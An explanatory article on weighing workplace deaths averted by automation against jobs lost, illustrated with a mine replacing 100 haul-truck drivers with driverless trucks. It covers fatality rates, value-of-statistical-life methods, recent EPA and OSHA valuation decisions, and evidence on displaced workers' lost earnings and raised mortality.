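# Weighing averted workplace deaths against job losses when work is automated

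## What is being weighed, and who decides

Automating dangerous work removes people from places where they could be killed or injured, but it often eliminates their jobs too. Economists and safety agencies can measure both effects and combine them in a single calculation, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone should. This tradeoff arises in factories, forests and warehouses and on highways, but a single workplace is enough to illustrate it.

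Suppose a remote open-pit mine employs 100 people to drive haul trucks, and a manufacturer offers its managers trucks that drive themselves. If the managers buy them, the drivers no longer risk a collision or a rollover, but they lose their wages, and some will struggle to find work nearby that pays as well. The new trucks may be safer for the mechanics and surveyors who use the same roads, or may bring new hazards. A few people get jobs supervising the fleet from a control room. The owners pay for the trucks and save on wages. The nearby town loses the drivers' spending, the government collects less income tax and pays out more in unemployment benefits, and buyers of the ore may get it a little cheaper.

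The standard tool for such a decision is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger. The analyst needs a price for a lost job and a price for a prevented death, which economists usually derive from how much money people will trade for a small cut in their own risk of dying. The total can be positive even if all 100 drivers end up worse off, because a plain sum doesn't account for who gains and who loses.

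The drivers who lose their jobs to automation are displaced workers, meaning people who lose a job because the work ends or a machine takes it over, not because of their own conduct. A driver fired for drinking is not displaced, and neither is one who retires when she had planned to.

Every figure in the comparison also depends on what would have happened without the automation. If the mine was going to close in five years anyway, the drivers lose only five years of work there because of the new trucks. If the managers would otherwise have kept the drivers and fitted collision alarms to the old trucks, the benefit of the driverless trucks is only the safety gain beyond what the alarms would have achieved.

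### How often work kills

Danger at work is usually expressed as a fatality rate, the number of work deaths per 100,000 full-time workers per year. Statisticians calculate it from hours worked, so two half-time workers count as one full-time worker. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives the formula as deaths times 200 million, divided by total hours worked. The 200 million is the number of hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

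The latest US figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), are 5,070 deaths in 2024, down 4 percent from 2023, and a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. Rates vary widely around that average. In the table, the rates for particular occupations come from the Bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*, and those for whole industries come from the trade publication Construction Dive, which reports the same census. The office rate is for 2022 and comes from the Bureau's *Number and rate of fatal work injuries, civilian workers*. The last column divides 100,000 by the rate to show roughly how many full-time jobs there are for each death a year.

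| Work | Fatality rate | Deaths in the year | Full-time jobs per yearly death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 | 900 |
| Underground mining machine operators | 35.6 | 12 | 2,800 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 | 3,900 |
| Construction laborers | 15.8 | 334 | 6,300 |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas (whole industry) | 13.8 | 92 | 7,200 |
| Construction (whole industry) | 9.2 | 1,034 | 10,900 |
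| All workers | 3.3 | 5,070 | 30,000 |
| Office and administrative support (2022) | 0.6 | 82 | 167,000 |

Logging has by far the highest rate, but it employs so few people (about 46,000, estimated from the rate and the count) that replacing every logger with a machine would avert at most 51 deaths a year. Truck driving is about a quarter as deadly per worker but accounts for almost a fifth of all deaths in the census. The rates for small occupations are also unstable. The rate for underground machine operators is based on twelve deaths, so one bad accident could change it a lot.

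At the mining industry's average rate of 13.8, the mine's 100 drivers would have an expected 0.0138 deaths a year, or one in about 72 years. At the rate for truck drivers in general, most of whom work on public roads, it would be one in 39 years. Neither rate fits haul-truck drivers well, but both are good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Over twenty years, the managers are weighing 100 jobs against roughly a quarter to a half of one expected death.

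Even that overstates the gain, because most displaced workers take other jobs that carry their own risks. A truck driver who becomes a construction laborer moves from a fatality rate of 25.7 to one of 15.8, so he keeps about 60 percent of his old risk. If he finds a job with average risk, he sheds most of it. The job-per-death figures in the table are therefore a best case, in which the machine removes all of the danger and displaced workers face none in their next jobs.

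Some deaths in the census have little to do with the worker's task. In 2024 the census included 263 suicides and 410 deaths from drug or alcohol overdose, together about 13 percent of the total. Replacing those workers with machines would have removed the deaths from the workplace statistics, but there is no reason to assume it would have prevented them.

National data give little sign that the work would have become safer anyway, without robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) lists a rate of 3.4 for 2015 and 3.3 for 2024, with a peak of 3.7 in 2022. Construction's rate has stayed between nine and ten for over a decade, according to Construction Dive. This is weak evidence about any particular mine, because an overall rate can hide progress in one industry and decline in another, but it is a reason not to assume that work will become safer with time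 alone.

Nonfatal injuries are far more common than deaths. Private employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses for 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers, the lowest count since the series began in 2003. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, questions whether the people and systems that produce these numbers still capture what happens on the shop floor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number and rate of nonfatal work injuries and illnesses in private industries* lists 1.2 cases per 100 workers in mining in 2024 and 3.0 in retail, although mining is many times deadlier. Either accidents in mines are rarer and much worse, or more of the minor ones go unreported. Deaths are harder to miss, which is one reason to base the comparison on them.

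### Office work

Much of the current argument about AI and jobs concerns office work, where few workers die on the job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, estimates that language models could in theory help with 90 percent of tasks in office and administrative jobs and 94 percent in computing and mathematical ones. In 2024 the census recorded 91 deaths in the first group of occupations and 12 in the second. If all of those jobs vanished and none of the displaced workers died in other jobs, the national toll would fall by about 2 percent. Preventing fatal injuries therefore cannot be a large part of the argument over automating offices, and the tradeoff between deaths and jobs mainly concerns physical work.

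### Deaths from disease

The census leaves out most deaths caused by work. It excludes deaths from illness unless an injury set off the illness, so a miner who dies of lung disease at 70 is not counted. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, estimates that occupational diseases kill 135,000 Americans a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. That is more than 25 times the number who die of injuries at work.

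The pattern is similar worldwide but less lopsided. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, attributes 2.6 million deaths a year to work-related disease and another 330,000 to accidents, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2024). A narrower joint estimate by the ILO and the World Health Organization (WHO) is almost 1.9 million for disease and injury together, according to WHO's *Environment, Climate Change, One Health and Migration (ECO)*.

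The two estimates from the same agency differ by a million deaths mostly because of how work-related deaths are estimated. A coroner can see that a truck crushed someone, but nobody can tell from one person's cancer whether the job caused it, so researchers estimate what share of each disease is due to work. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (2023), a peer-reviewed study of the year 2019, used this approach. The calculation starts from a risk ratio, RR, which is how many times as likely a disease is among people with some exposure as among people without it. If a fraction p of the population has the exposure, the standard formula for the share of cases due to it is p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)). When one adult in ten breathes a dust that doubles the risk of a disease, the share is 0.1 / 1.1, so about 9 percent of deaths from the disease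 are counted as work-related. The total therefore depends heavily on which exposures and diseases the researchers include.

A robot that takes over welding or spraying may prevent more deaths by keeping fumes out of people's lungs than by preventing accidents, but those deaths would have come decades later and would not appear in a census of injuries. Losing a job, or fearing its loss, can damage health. In April 2026 the ILO attributed about 840,000 deaths a year to psychosocial risks at work, including long hours, harassment and job insecurity, according to AIHA's *ILO Estimates Effects of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (2026). This is the main qualification to the point about offices. Software that shortened very long working days could prevent some of these deaths, and software that left people afraid for their jobs could add to them, but neither effect would show up in the fatality rate.

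### What robots can do, and at what price

How much dangerous work could machines take over now? The broadest recent attempt at an answer is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which introduced a robot exposure index in September 2026. It counts as a robot any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, and it rates how well such machines can perform the tasks that make up each job. (Economists who study factories use "robot exposure" for something else, an estimate of robots per 1,000 workers in an area, calculated from its mix of industries.)

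By this measure robots can already do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs rank high, while nursing and general repair rank low because present robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, so both the danger and the risk of losing their jobs fall largely on people with few resources.

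Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past pace, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, contrasts packing with welding. Robots can do 97 percent of packing work, and it is among the jobs where they compete on cost. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

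The forty-year figure assumes that robot prices will keep falling by about 3 percent a year, so a breakthrough in cheap hardware would shorten it. According to the same report, however, a further 20 percent cut in robot prices would raise the competitive share to only 0.8 percent of working hours. Each year, robots also become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that was previously beyond them.

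Dangerous jobs and jobs exposed to automation overlap only in part. Truck driving is both dangerous and highly exposed. General maintenance and repair workers die at a rate of 10.8, three times the average, but robots can do little of their work. Where robots could do a dangerous job but would cost too much, waiting for the market to automate it means leaving people in it, possibly for decades.

### Who decides

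Several parties influence how fast dangerous work goes to machines, and each feels a different part of the cost.

Firms decide first whether to automate. Managers compare the price of a machine with the wages it saves, and they count a death only as far as it costs the firm money through insurance, fines, stopped production and the risk premium, which is the extra pay a dangerous job offers over a similar safe one. The National Safety Council puts the cost of US work injuries in 2024 at $181.4 billion, but injured workers, their families and the public bear much of that. Displaced workers, their families and the public likewise bear the losses from layoffs once severance pay runs out. Managers can also see job losses more easily than averted deaths. At one expected death in 72 years, most people who run the mine will retire without knowing whether the new trucks saved anybody, but they will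 know the names of the drivers they laid off.

Unions have a stake in both workplace deaths and job losses because the same members face both risks. The AFL-CIO has published its annual report on workplace deaths for 35 years. But members who lose their jobs usually leave the union, which gives unions good reason to favor machines that take over heavy lifting or work in toxic fumes and leave the worker employed. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* identifies a useful role for unions and works councils, the bodies that represent employees inside many European firms, in steering new technology toward uses that benefit workers.

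Safety regulators, such as the Mine Safety and Health Administration in the United States, are accountable for deaths and injuries, while layoffs are mostly another agency's responsibility. This may give them a reason to favor automation that makes work safer, but they also have a reason to be cautious. People will blame a regulator if a driverless truck it approved kills someone, but they don't blame it for deaths under the arrangement they were used to.

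For legislatures, job losses mean lost tax revenue, higher spending on benefits and angry voters. Legislatures also have the widest set of tools. They can subsidize safer equipment, pay for retraining, or change taxes that make a machine cheaper than a person. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that who captures the gains from automation depends on such choices, as well as on who owns the machines and how much bargaining power workers have. Of the deciders listed here, only legislatures and regulators have a duty to third parties, meaning people who are hurt by the work but do not do it. For example, a family killed in a collision with a truck is not counted in the census of work deaths and has no vote in the company or the union.

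## How a prevented death is given a value

The mine's managers can look up what their drivers earn, but there is no market price for preventing the one death they can expect every 39 to 72 years. Economists infer a value from the money people already accept for taking small risks.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. If 10,000 workers accept the riskier job, one more of them dies in an average year than would have died in the safer job, and together they collect $10 million in extra pay. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. It equals the extra pay divided by the extra probability of dying, here $1,000 / 0.0001. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which of the 10,000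 will die.

The same calculation works for people who buy safety. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of people who pay $10 on average to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, which makes the VSL $1 million. The evidence can come from what people pay for safer cars or bicycle helmets, or from surveys that ask them directly. A known weakness of surveys is that respondents often offer about the same amount for a small cut in risk as for one twice as large, so the smaller cut gives a VSL about twice as high.

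### Estimates from wages

No two real jobs differ only in danger, so economists compare thousands of workers at once with a wage regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay varies with one factor while holding others fixed. A typical one looks like this:

ln(wage) = a + b × (fatality rate) + c × (education, experience, region and so on) + error

The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay for each additional death per 100,000 workers. If b is 0.002, a worker on $50,000 a year earns an extra $100 for each additional death per 100,000, and $100 × 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million. The VSL would be $5 million if b were 0.001 and $15 million if b were 0.003. The estimate therefore depends on measuring pay differences of a tenth of a percent, and several things can distort differences that small.

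The data leave out some job traits that affect wages. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, noisy, remote or at night. If employers pay extra for those traits and the data omit them, the regression estimate includes that extra pay in the payment for risk, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes out too high. If dangerous jobs have pleasant traits that the data omit, such as working outdoors without a boss nearby, the VSL comes out too low.

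Differences between workers cause a similar problem. People who could earn a lot anywhere tend to give up some of that pay for safer work, so safe jobs have many well-paid workers and the extra pay for danger looks smaller than it is. But some people are unusually good at dangerous work, and their high pay partly reflects skill, which has the opposite effect.

Workers may also misjudge the risk. If the true extra risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year but they believe it is 1 in 20,000, workers who want $10 million per expected death will accept $500 a year in extra pay. An analyst who divides that by the true risk gets $5 million, which is too low. If workers overestimate the risk, the analyst's figure will be too high.

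Weak bargaining power lowers the estimate too. Where the mine is the only large employer within a day's drive, a driver can't threaten to leave for a safer job, so the managers can pay little or nothing extra for danger. In the regression, his lack of choice looks like indifference to the risk. A wage-based VSL is most credible where workers know the dangers and can easily change jobs, but many people in the most dangerous occupations have neither advantage.

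Dupuy and Galichon (2015), in *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity*, a paper they revised in 2021, tackle one part of this problem by using a second kind of evidence, namely who works where. In their model, a worker values a job for its wage, for its other features (including its danger) and for personal reasons that vary at random. A firm values a worker for what he produces, minus his wage. High pay in a risky job can therefore mean that workers demand compensation or that they are especially productive there, and wages alone can't separate the two. The pattern of who takes which job can. If many workers of a given type take a dangerous job that pays barely more than a safe one, they can't mind the danger much. In the model's notation, the value that workers of type x put on the features of job y is

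α(x, y) = σ₁ ln π(x, y) − w(x, y) + c(x)

where π is how common that pairing of worker and job is, w is the wage, σ₁ measures how much personal taste varies, and c is a constant for each type of worker.

Dupuy and Galichon combined the census of fatal injuries with a 2017 survey of US workers. They found that workers disliked an additional risk of 13 deaths per 100,000 as much as a pay cut of about 2.3 percent, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.3 million in 2017 dollars. An ordinary wage regression on the same data gave $9.7 million. Workers would accept the additional risk for about $820 a year under the first estimate and about $1,270 under the second.

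The $3 million gap is not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that ordinary regressions overstate the VSL, but it does show how much a reasonable change of method can shift the estimate. Dupuy and Galichon acknowledge that the new method still does not correct for traits of workers and jobs that are missing from the data.

### Official values

Government agencies use one standard value because they can't choose a new estimate for every decision. The US Department of Transportation's (DOT) *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, sets DOT's value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. DOT raises the figure each year to account for inflation and for growth in real incomes, which lets people afford to give up more for safety. The figure has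 risen 56 percent since 2012. Consumer prices rose by about 40 percent over those years, which leaves an increase of roughly 11 percent after inflation to account for real income growth.

DOT's value for 2017 was $10.2 million, close to the ordinary regression's $9.7 million and well above the structural estimate of $6.3 million. At $14.2 million per prevented death, taking the mine's 100 drivers out of danger is worth between $196,000 and $365,000 a year, depending on which of the two fatality rates applies. This is about $2,000 to $3,700 per driver, before accounting for the risks of their next jobs.

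Britain's transport ministry values a prevented road death at a little over £2 million, or around $3 million, about a fifth of DOT's figure. British incomes are lower than American ones, but by much less than that. Most of the difference comes from method, since the British figure is based on 1990s surveys that asked people what they would pay for safer roads, while the American one is based on wages. A project that easily passes a cost-benefit test in the United States could therefore fail one in Britain, even with the same machines and the same number of deaths averted.

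For poorer countries, analysts often take a rich country's VSL and shrink it in line with income:

local VSL = US VSL × (local income / US income)^e

The exponent e, the income elasticity, is how fast willingness to pay for safety rises with income. In a country with a tenth of US income, $14.2 million becomes $1.4 million if e is 1 and only about $450,000 if e is 1.5, so the choice of exponent alone can cut the value of a prevented death by two-thirds. EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026) describes a model of cleaner air in 136 low- and middle-income countries. The model put the value of 9.43 million fewer deaths a year at 8.4 trillion international dollars, a unit adjusted for local prices, or about 890,000 per death, which is between the two values above.

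A low VSL doesn't automatically tip the comparison against automation in poorer countries, because the wages lost there are lower too. If VSL is scaled to income with an exponent of 1, both fall in the same proportion, but with a higher exponent the value of prevented deaths falls faster than the value of lost jobs.

### Years of life, injuries and lost pay

The VSL is the same for every death, whether a rollover kills a 30-year-old driver or lung disease kills a retired miner of 70. Some analysts prefer to count the years lost. The simplest way to price a life-year is to divide the VSL by the years a typical person in the wage studies has left. If that is 40 years, a VSL of $14.2 million comes to $355,000 per life-year. A death that shortens a life by 15 years would then count for $5.3 million, and one that shortens it by 50 years for $17.8 million.

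Valuing a prevented death by the years of life saved matters for automation because machines that prevent accidents mostly save younger people, while those that reduce exposure to dust and fumes mostly save older ones. Critics object that this method places a lower value on older people's lives, and there is little evidence that people value safety in strict proportion to their remaining years. US officials tried a lower value for people over 70 in 2003 but dropped it because of protests.

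Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) measure health as well as length of life. A year in full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a year with an illness usually scores somewhere between. If a miner lives ten years with a lung disease that reduces his quality of life to 0.6, he loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 QALYs, even if the disease doesn't shorten his life. British government guidance values a QALY at around £70,000, so his loss would be worth about £280,000. QALYs let an analyst compare a disabling disease with a fatal fall, but someone has to rate life with the disease, and people who have a condition often rate it less harshly than people who imagine having it.

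American transport analysts use QALY losses to price nonfatal injuries as fractions of the VSL. The table applies the standard fractions to $14.2 million.

| Severity | Example | Share of VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Sprained finger | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | Crushed finger | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | Crushed hand or arm | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | Ruptured spleen | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
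| Critical | Severed spinal cord | 0.593 | $8.4 million |

Injuries can outweigh deaths in such a calculation. If all 2.4 million injuries and illnesses that private employers reported for 2025 were minor, they would still total about $102 billion, compared with $72 billion for the 5,070 deaths in 2024. The comparison is rough because the fractions used to value injuries were made for road crashes, and many reported cases are milder than a crash injury. Even so, a machine that prevents thousands of back strains but no deaths may be worth more than one that prevents a rare fatal accident.

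The measure that gives the lowest value adds up medical bills and lost pay. A worker of 40 who earns $55,000 and would have worked another 25 years loses $1.4 million in wages, or a little under $1 million after discounting future years at 3 percent. This is close to what insurers and courts deal with, and accountants can check it. But it values a retired miner's death at little more than his hospital bill, and it leaves out what workers would be willing to pay to stay alive. A firm that uses this measure to decide whether to buy a machine will count less than a tenth of the benefit that DOT would.

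### The EPA stops pricing some deaths

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which for decades had put a dollar value on more averted deaths than any other US regulator, stopped doing so for most of them. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, dates the change to January 12. In its economic analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometers across). The agency will still count emissions in tons, and it promises to return to dollar values once it is confident enough in its models.

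Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, describes the change more broadly, as the end of a longstanding practice of calculating the health benefits of air pollution limits. The agency's own wording names only PM2.5 and ozone, but the practical difference is small. The EPA acknowledges that those two pollutants accounted for most, if not all, of the benefits given a dollar value in many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. The turbine rule, for example, limits nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide. Both form fine particles in the air, and nitrogen oxides also form ozone. The rule's analysis puts industry's net savings at $34 million to $87 million through 2032 at a 3 percent discount rate, but gives no dollar figure for health. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*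 (2026) reported that the policy applies to all proposals from the agency's air office.

The EPA justifies this by saying that its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are harder to measure. A spokesperson told Axios, in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering." That is right for the national air-quality standards, because the law requires the agency to set them on health grounds alone, as Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* explains.

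The defense is weaker for other rules. Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still publishes compliance costs, which are also uncertain. Publishing a wide range would be a better response to uncertainty than leaving the benefits out, since a reader who sees only the costs will tend to treat the benefits as zero. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November 2026 that the health benefits lost by repealing greenhouse gas limits for power plants were worth more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. In May the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that it was developing a new way to price health benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

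Neither of the two main US workplace safety agencies appears to have adopted a general policy like the EPA's, but one recent proposal from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also gives no dollar value for deaths. *Walking-Working Surfaces* (2026), published in April, would remove a 2036 deadline for fitting fall protection to tall fixed ladders. It estimates that employers in one industrial sector would save over $3.6 billion. OSHA does not cite the EPA's policy. It says it gave no value for deaths because it can't tell whether any of the 11.4 deaths a year that its 2016 rule was expected to prevent, across all types of ladder, would involve the tall fixed ladders covered by the proposal.

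A rough calculation was still possible. At DOT's value, $3.6 billion is equivalent to preventing about 250 deaths, or as many as the 2016 ladder rules were supposed to prevent in 22 years. On those numbers, the proposal would probably pass a cost-benefit test. But the savings estimate uses a cost of $55,000 per ladder from an industry petition. OSHA's 2016 estimate was $8.5 million for the whole country, assuming that employers would replace most old ladders by the deadline anyway. At that cost, preventing a single death would justify the deadline. Putting a dollar value on the deaths would have shown that the dispute is mostly about costs.

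OSHA must show that a standard reduces a significant risk and that an industry as a whole can afford it. It does not have to show that the standard's benefits exceed its costs, so putting a dollar value on deaths would not have settled the legal question.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) put a dollar value on deaths in its most recent major rule, the 2024 limits on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs. Its analysis projects the value of avoided illness and death over 60 years. On November 10, 2026, the agency proposed keeping the exposure limit but changing the requirements for monitoring and medical checks, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). Barab, a critic of the change, argues in *MSHA Silica Proposal* (2026) that a new error margin would in practice let exposure reach 60 micrograms per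 cubic meter, above the limit of 50, before a mine is in violation. Barab also says the 2024 rule was projected to prevent 1,000 deaths. At $14.2 million each, those deaths would come to $14.2 billion before discounting, so even a modest loss of protection would have a substantial cost.

### Whether a life can have a price

The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, as they do when they choose a job or a car. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has an implied VSL of $10 million, but that does not mean the worker would accept $10 million to be killed. Economists give this explanation to the many people who find putting a money value on preventing a death offensive because they believe a life has no price.

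Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, adds a practical argument. A society without risk is impossible, and there isn't enough money to prevent every death, so someone must decide which risks to reduce first. Critics who reject the method should say what they would use instead. An agency that refuses to name a figure still implies one each time it approves or rejects a safety measure, and these figures may differ widely between decisions.

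The reply works well for small risks that people knowingly accept, but some dangerous jobs carry large risks. At 110.4 deaths per 100,000 a year, a logger who works for 30 years has about a 1 in 30 chance of dying on the job. People usually want more money for each additional unit of risk as their total risk grows, so a rate taken from small risks probably undervalues large ones.

Agencies also apply the same figure to people who are not paid for the risk they face, such as a family in a car beside a heavy truck.

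Shrader-Frechette defends the method overall but concedes that poor people can't pay as much as rich people to avoid a risk, so willingness to pay partly measures wealth. US agencies reduce this problem by using one national figure for everybody, but it returns when analysts scale the figure down for poorer countries. Shrader-Frechette suggests weighting the results in favor of the worst-off, which would apply to lost wages as well as averted deaths.

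Finally, the VSL is based on trades that people make for themselves. A driver who takes a risky job accepts the danger in return for extra pay. When the managers buy driverless trucks, they decide for him, and he may lose his wage along with the danger. They can use the VSL to estimate how much he would have paid for the extra safety, but not whether he would have given up his job for it.

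## How the loss of a job is counted

An analyst following standard practice would count the wages of the mine's 100 drivers as savings and enter nothing for the loss of their jobs. This makes sense only under an assumption about what the drivers do next.

Counting a saved wage as a gain assumes that the wage equals the worker's opportunity cost, the value of what he would otherwise have produced. Suppose a truck driver at a mine earns $60,000 a year and could get another job at the same pay. If pay reflects what a worker produces, keeping him at the mine costs the rest of the economy $60,000 worth of work a year. If a machine drives the truck instead, the economy gets both the ore and his work elsewhere, so the saved wage is a real gain and the driver is no worse off. Hafstead and Williams (2019), in *Jobs and Environmental Regulation*, quote the usual summary of this view, "jobs are a cost,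 not a benefit," and largely accept it, but they point out that the wage is often a poor measure of opportunity cost.

If the driver spends a year out of work, the economy gains only the value of his free time. Economists value that time at his reservation wage, the lowest pay at which he would take a job. If his reservation wage is $20,000, an analyst who counted a saving of $60,000 has overstated the gain by $40,000. If he then finds a job at $48,000, the overstatement is $12,000 a year for as long as the pay gap lasts. Counting the displaced worker's loss as a separate cost corrects the error. Walker, who studied workers in industries under new US air pollution rules, likewise counts no cost for a worker who changes employers without much loss of pay, but does count one for a worker who loses job-specific skills or stays unemployed for long.

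### The dispute over counting job losses

Most of this debate has been about environmental rules, but the reasoning applies to any decision that ends jobs. In *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), the legal scholars Masur and Posner argued that US agencies should predict how many workers a rule will make unemployed and multiply that number by a dollar cost, possibly more than $100,000 per worker. Agencies often estimated job losses without explaining how they weighed them against the rule's net benefits.

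*The Unemployment Costs of Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Masur and Posner's answer to the objection that unemployment is only an indirect effect of a rule. The direct cost of a smokestack filter and the indirect cost of a laid-off worker's job search are both real, and they see no coherent reason to count only the filter.

Few economists deny that some displaced workers lose a lot, but they disagree more about how much this changes the total. Bartik (2013), in *Social Costs of Jobs Lost Due to Environmental Regulations*, also finds that the cost could exceed $100,000 per permanently lost job, but this is only 8 to 32 percent of what the job would have paid. For a $60,000 job that would have lasted 20 years, worth about $890,000 today at a 3 percent discount rate, the cost would be roughly $71,000 to $286,000. The cost is lower than the lost pay because workers find other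 jobs, free time has some value, and employers gain when wages fall. Bartik concludes that job losses typically add less than 10 percent to the other costs of an environmental rule, and in a later version of the paper adds that they could still change a close decision. The 10 percent figure doesn't carry over to automation, because job losses are a side effect of environmental rules, while the savings from driverless trucks come largely from eliminating jobs.

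Hafstead and Williams point out that an industry can shrink without laying anyone off. US employers replace roughly 40 percent of their workers in a typical year, so an industry with that turnover could shrink by 20 percent in a year by halving its hiring. Reduced hiring still hurts people looking for work, but nobody loses skills built over a career that are useful only at one firm. Gains elsewhere are also easy to miss. If cheaper ore lets a steel mill hire, no one will trace the new jobs back to the mine, but the new steelworkers' gain offsets part of the drivers' loss.

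The firm's costs may already reflect the job losses. If the drivers and the mine bargained over every consequence of automation, the managers would weigh the drivers' losses when deciding whether to buy the trucks, and an analyst who added those losses to the firm's costs could count them twice. Hafstead and Williams suggest asking whether a tax on layoffs would improve the outcome. If it would, firms are ignoring part of the cost of layoffs. That seems more likely at a mine where the drivers have no say in the purchase.

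Legal Planet's *Accounting For Job Loss* (2015) accepts that the special harms of losing a job belong in cost-benefit analysis, but only if analysts count them for everything else as well as for regulations. Analysts would then assign the same cost to each job lost to a budget cut as to one lost to a safety rule.

### What displaced workers lose in pay

The standard evidence comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, a 1993 paper by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that used the earnings records Pennsylvania employers file for unemployment insurance. It followed workers who had spent at least six years at one firm and left when it was shrinking sharply, and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. It used the second group's earnings to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what the displaced workers would otherwise have earned. Six years later, the displaced workers were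 still earning about 25 percent less than that.

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed men in the same records for longer. The men's earnings were about 40 percent below the expected level in the year after displacement and still about 15 percent below it after eleven years. These figures cover only men with some earnings in every year from 1980 to 1986, so they leave out those who never worked again. The average man in the full sample lost about $200,000 in lifetime earnings, discounted at a real interest rate of 4 percent.

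Workers lose much more in earnings when they are laid off during high unemployment. In a 2011 study of long-tenure workers who lost their jobs in US mass layoffs, Davis and von Wachter estimated the present value of lost earnings at 1.4 years of previous pay when unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For a driver earning $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 and $168,000 respectively.

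The choice between those two figures can make a large difference to the total. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, applied the figure of 2.8 years to an EPA rule on toxic emissions from power plants and added $2 billion to the rule's estimated cost. That figure is for long-serving workers who lose their jobs in a deep slump, and few people who lose work because of a regulation fit that description. Hafstead and Williams doubt that mass-layoff estimates apply to ordinary job changes, since by their calculation more than a quarter of the labor force changes industry in a typical year. The estimates fit the mine better, because 100 people with the same skills would start looking for work in the same small town at the same time.

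The size of the loss also depends on where the worker lives. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023), Bertheau and colleagues applied the same method to employment records from seven European countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least, and those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job. In all seven countries, much of the fall in wages came from losing an employer that paid more than others for similar workers.

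### Job loss and death

Displacement can also shorten lives, which complicates any comparison between averted deaths and lost jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to Social Security death records through 2006. Their main sample was about 21,600 men born between 1930 and 1959 who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at a firm with at least 50 workers. They classed a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's employment the next year was at least 30 percent below its earlier peak. About 7,300 men met that definition. Their model was

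ln(p / (1 − p)) = δD + βx + year effects + age effects

where p is the chance that a man alive at the start of a year dies during it, D is 1 if he has been through a displacement and 0 otherwise, and x describes his earnings before 1980. Because p is small, δ is roughly the proportional rise in his death rate.

For men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The gap narrowed over time but was still 10 to 15 percent after 20 years. If the gap lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men displaced close to retirement showed little effect, perhaps because they could soon draw pensions and had fewer working years left to lose.

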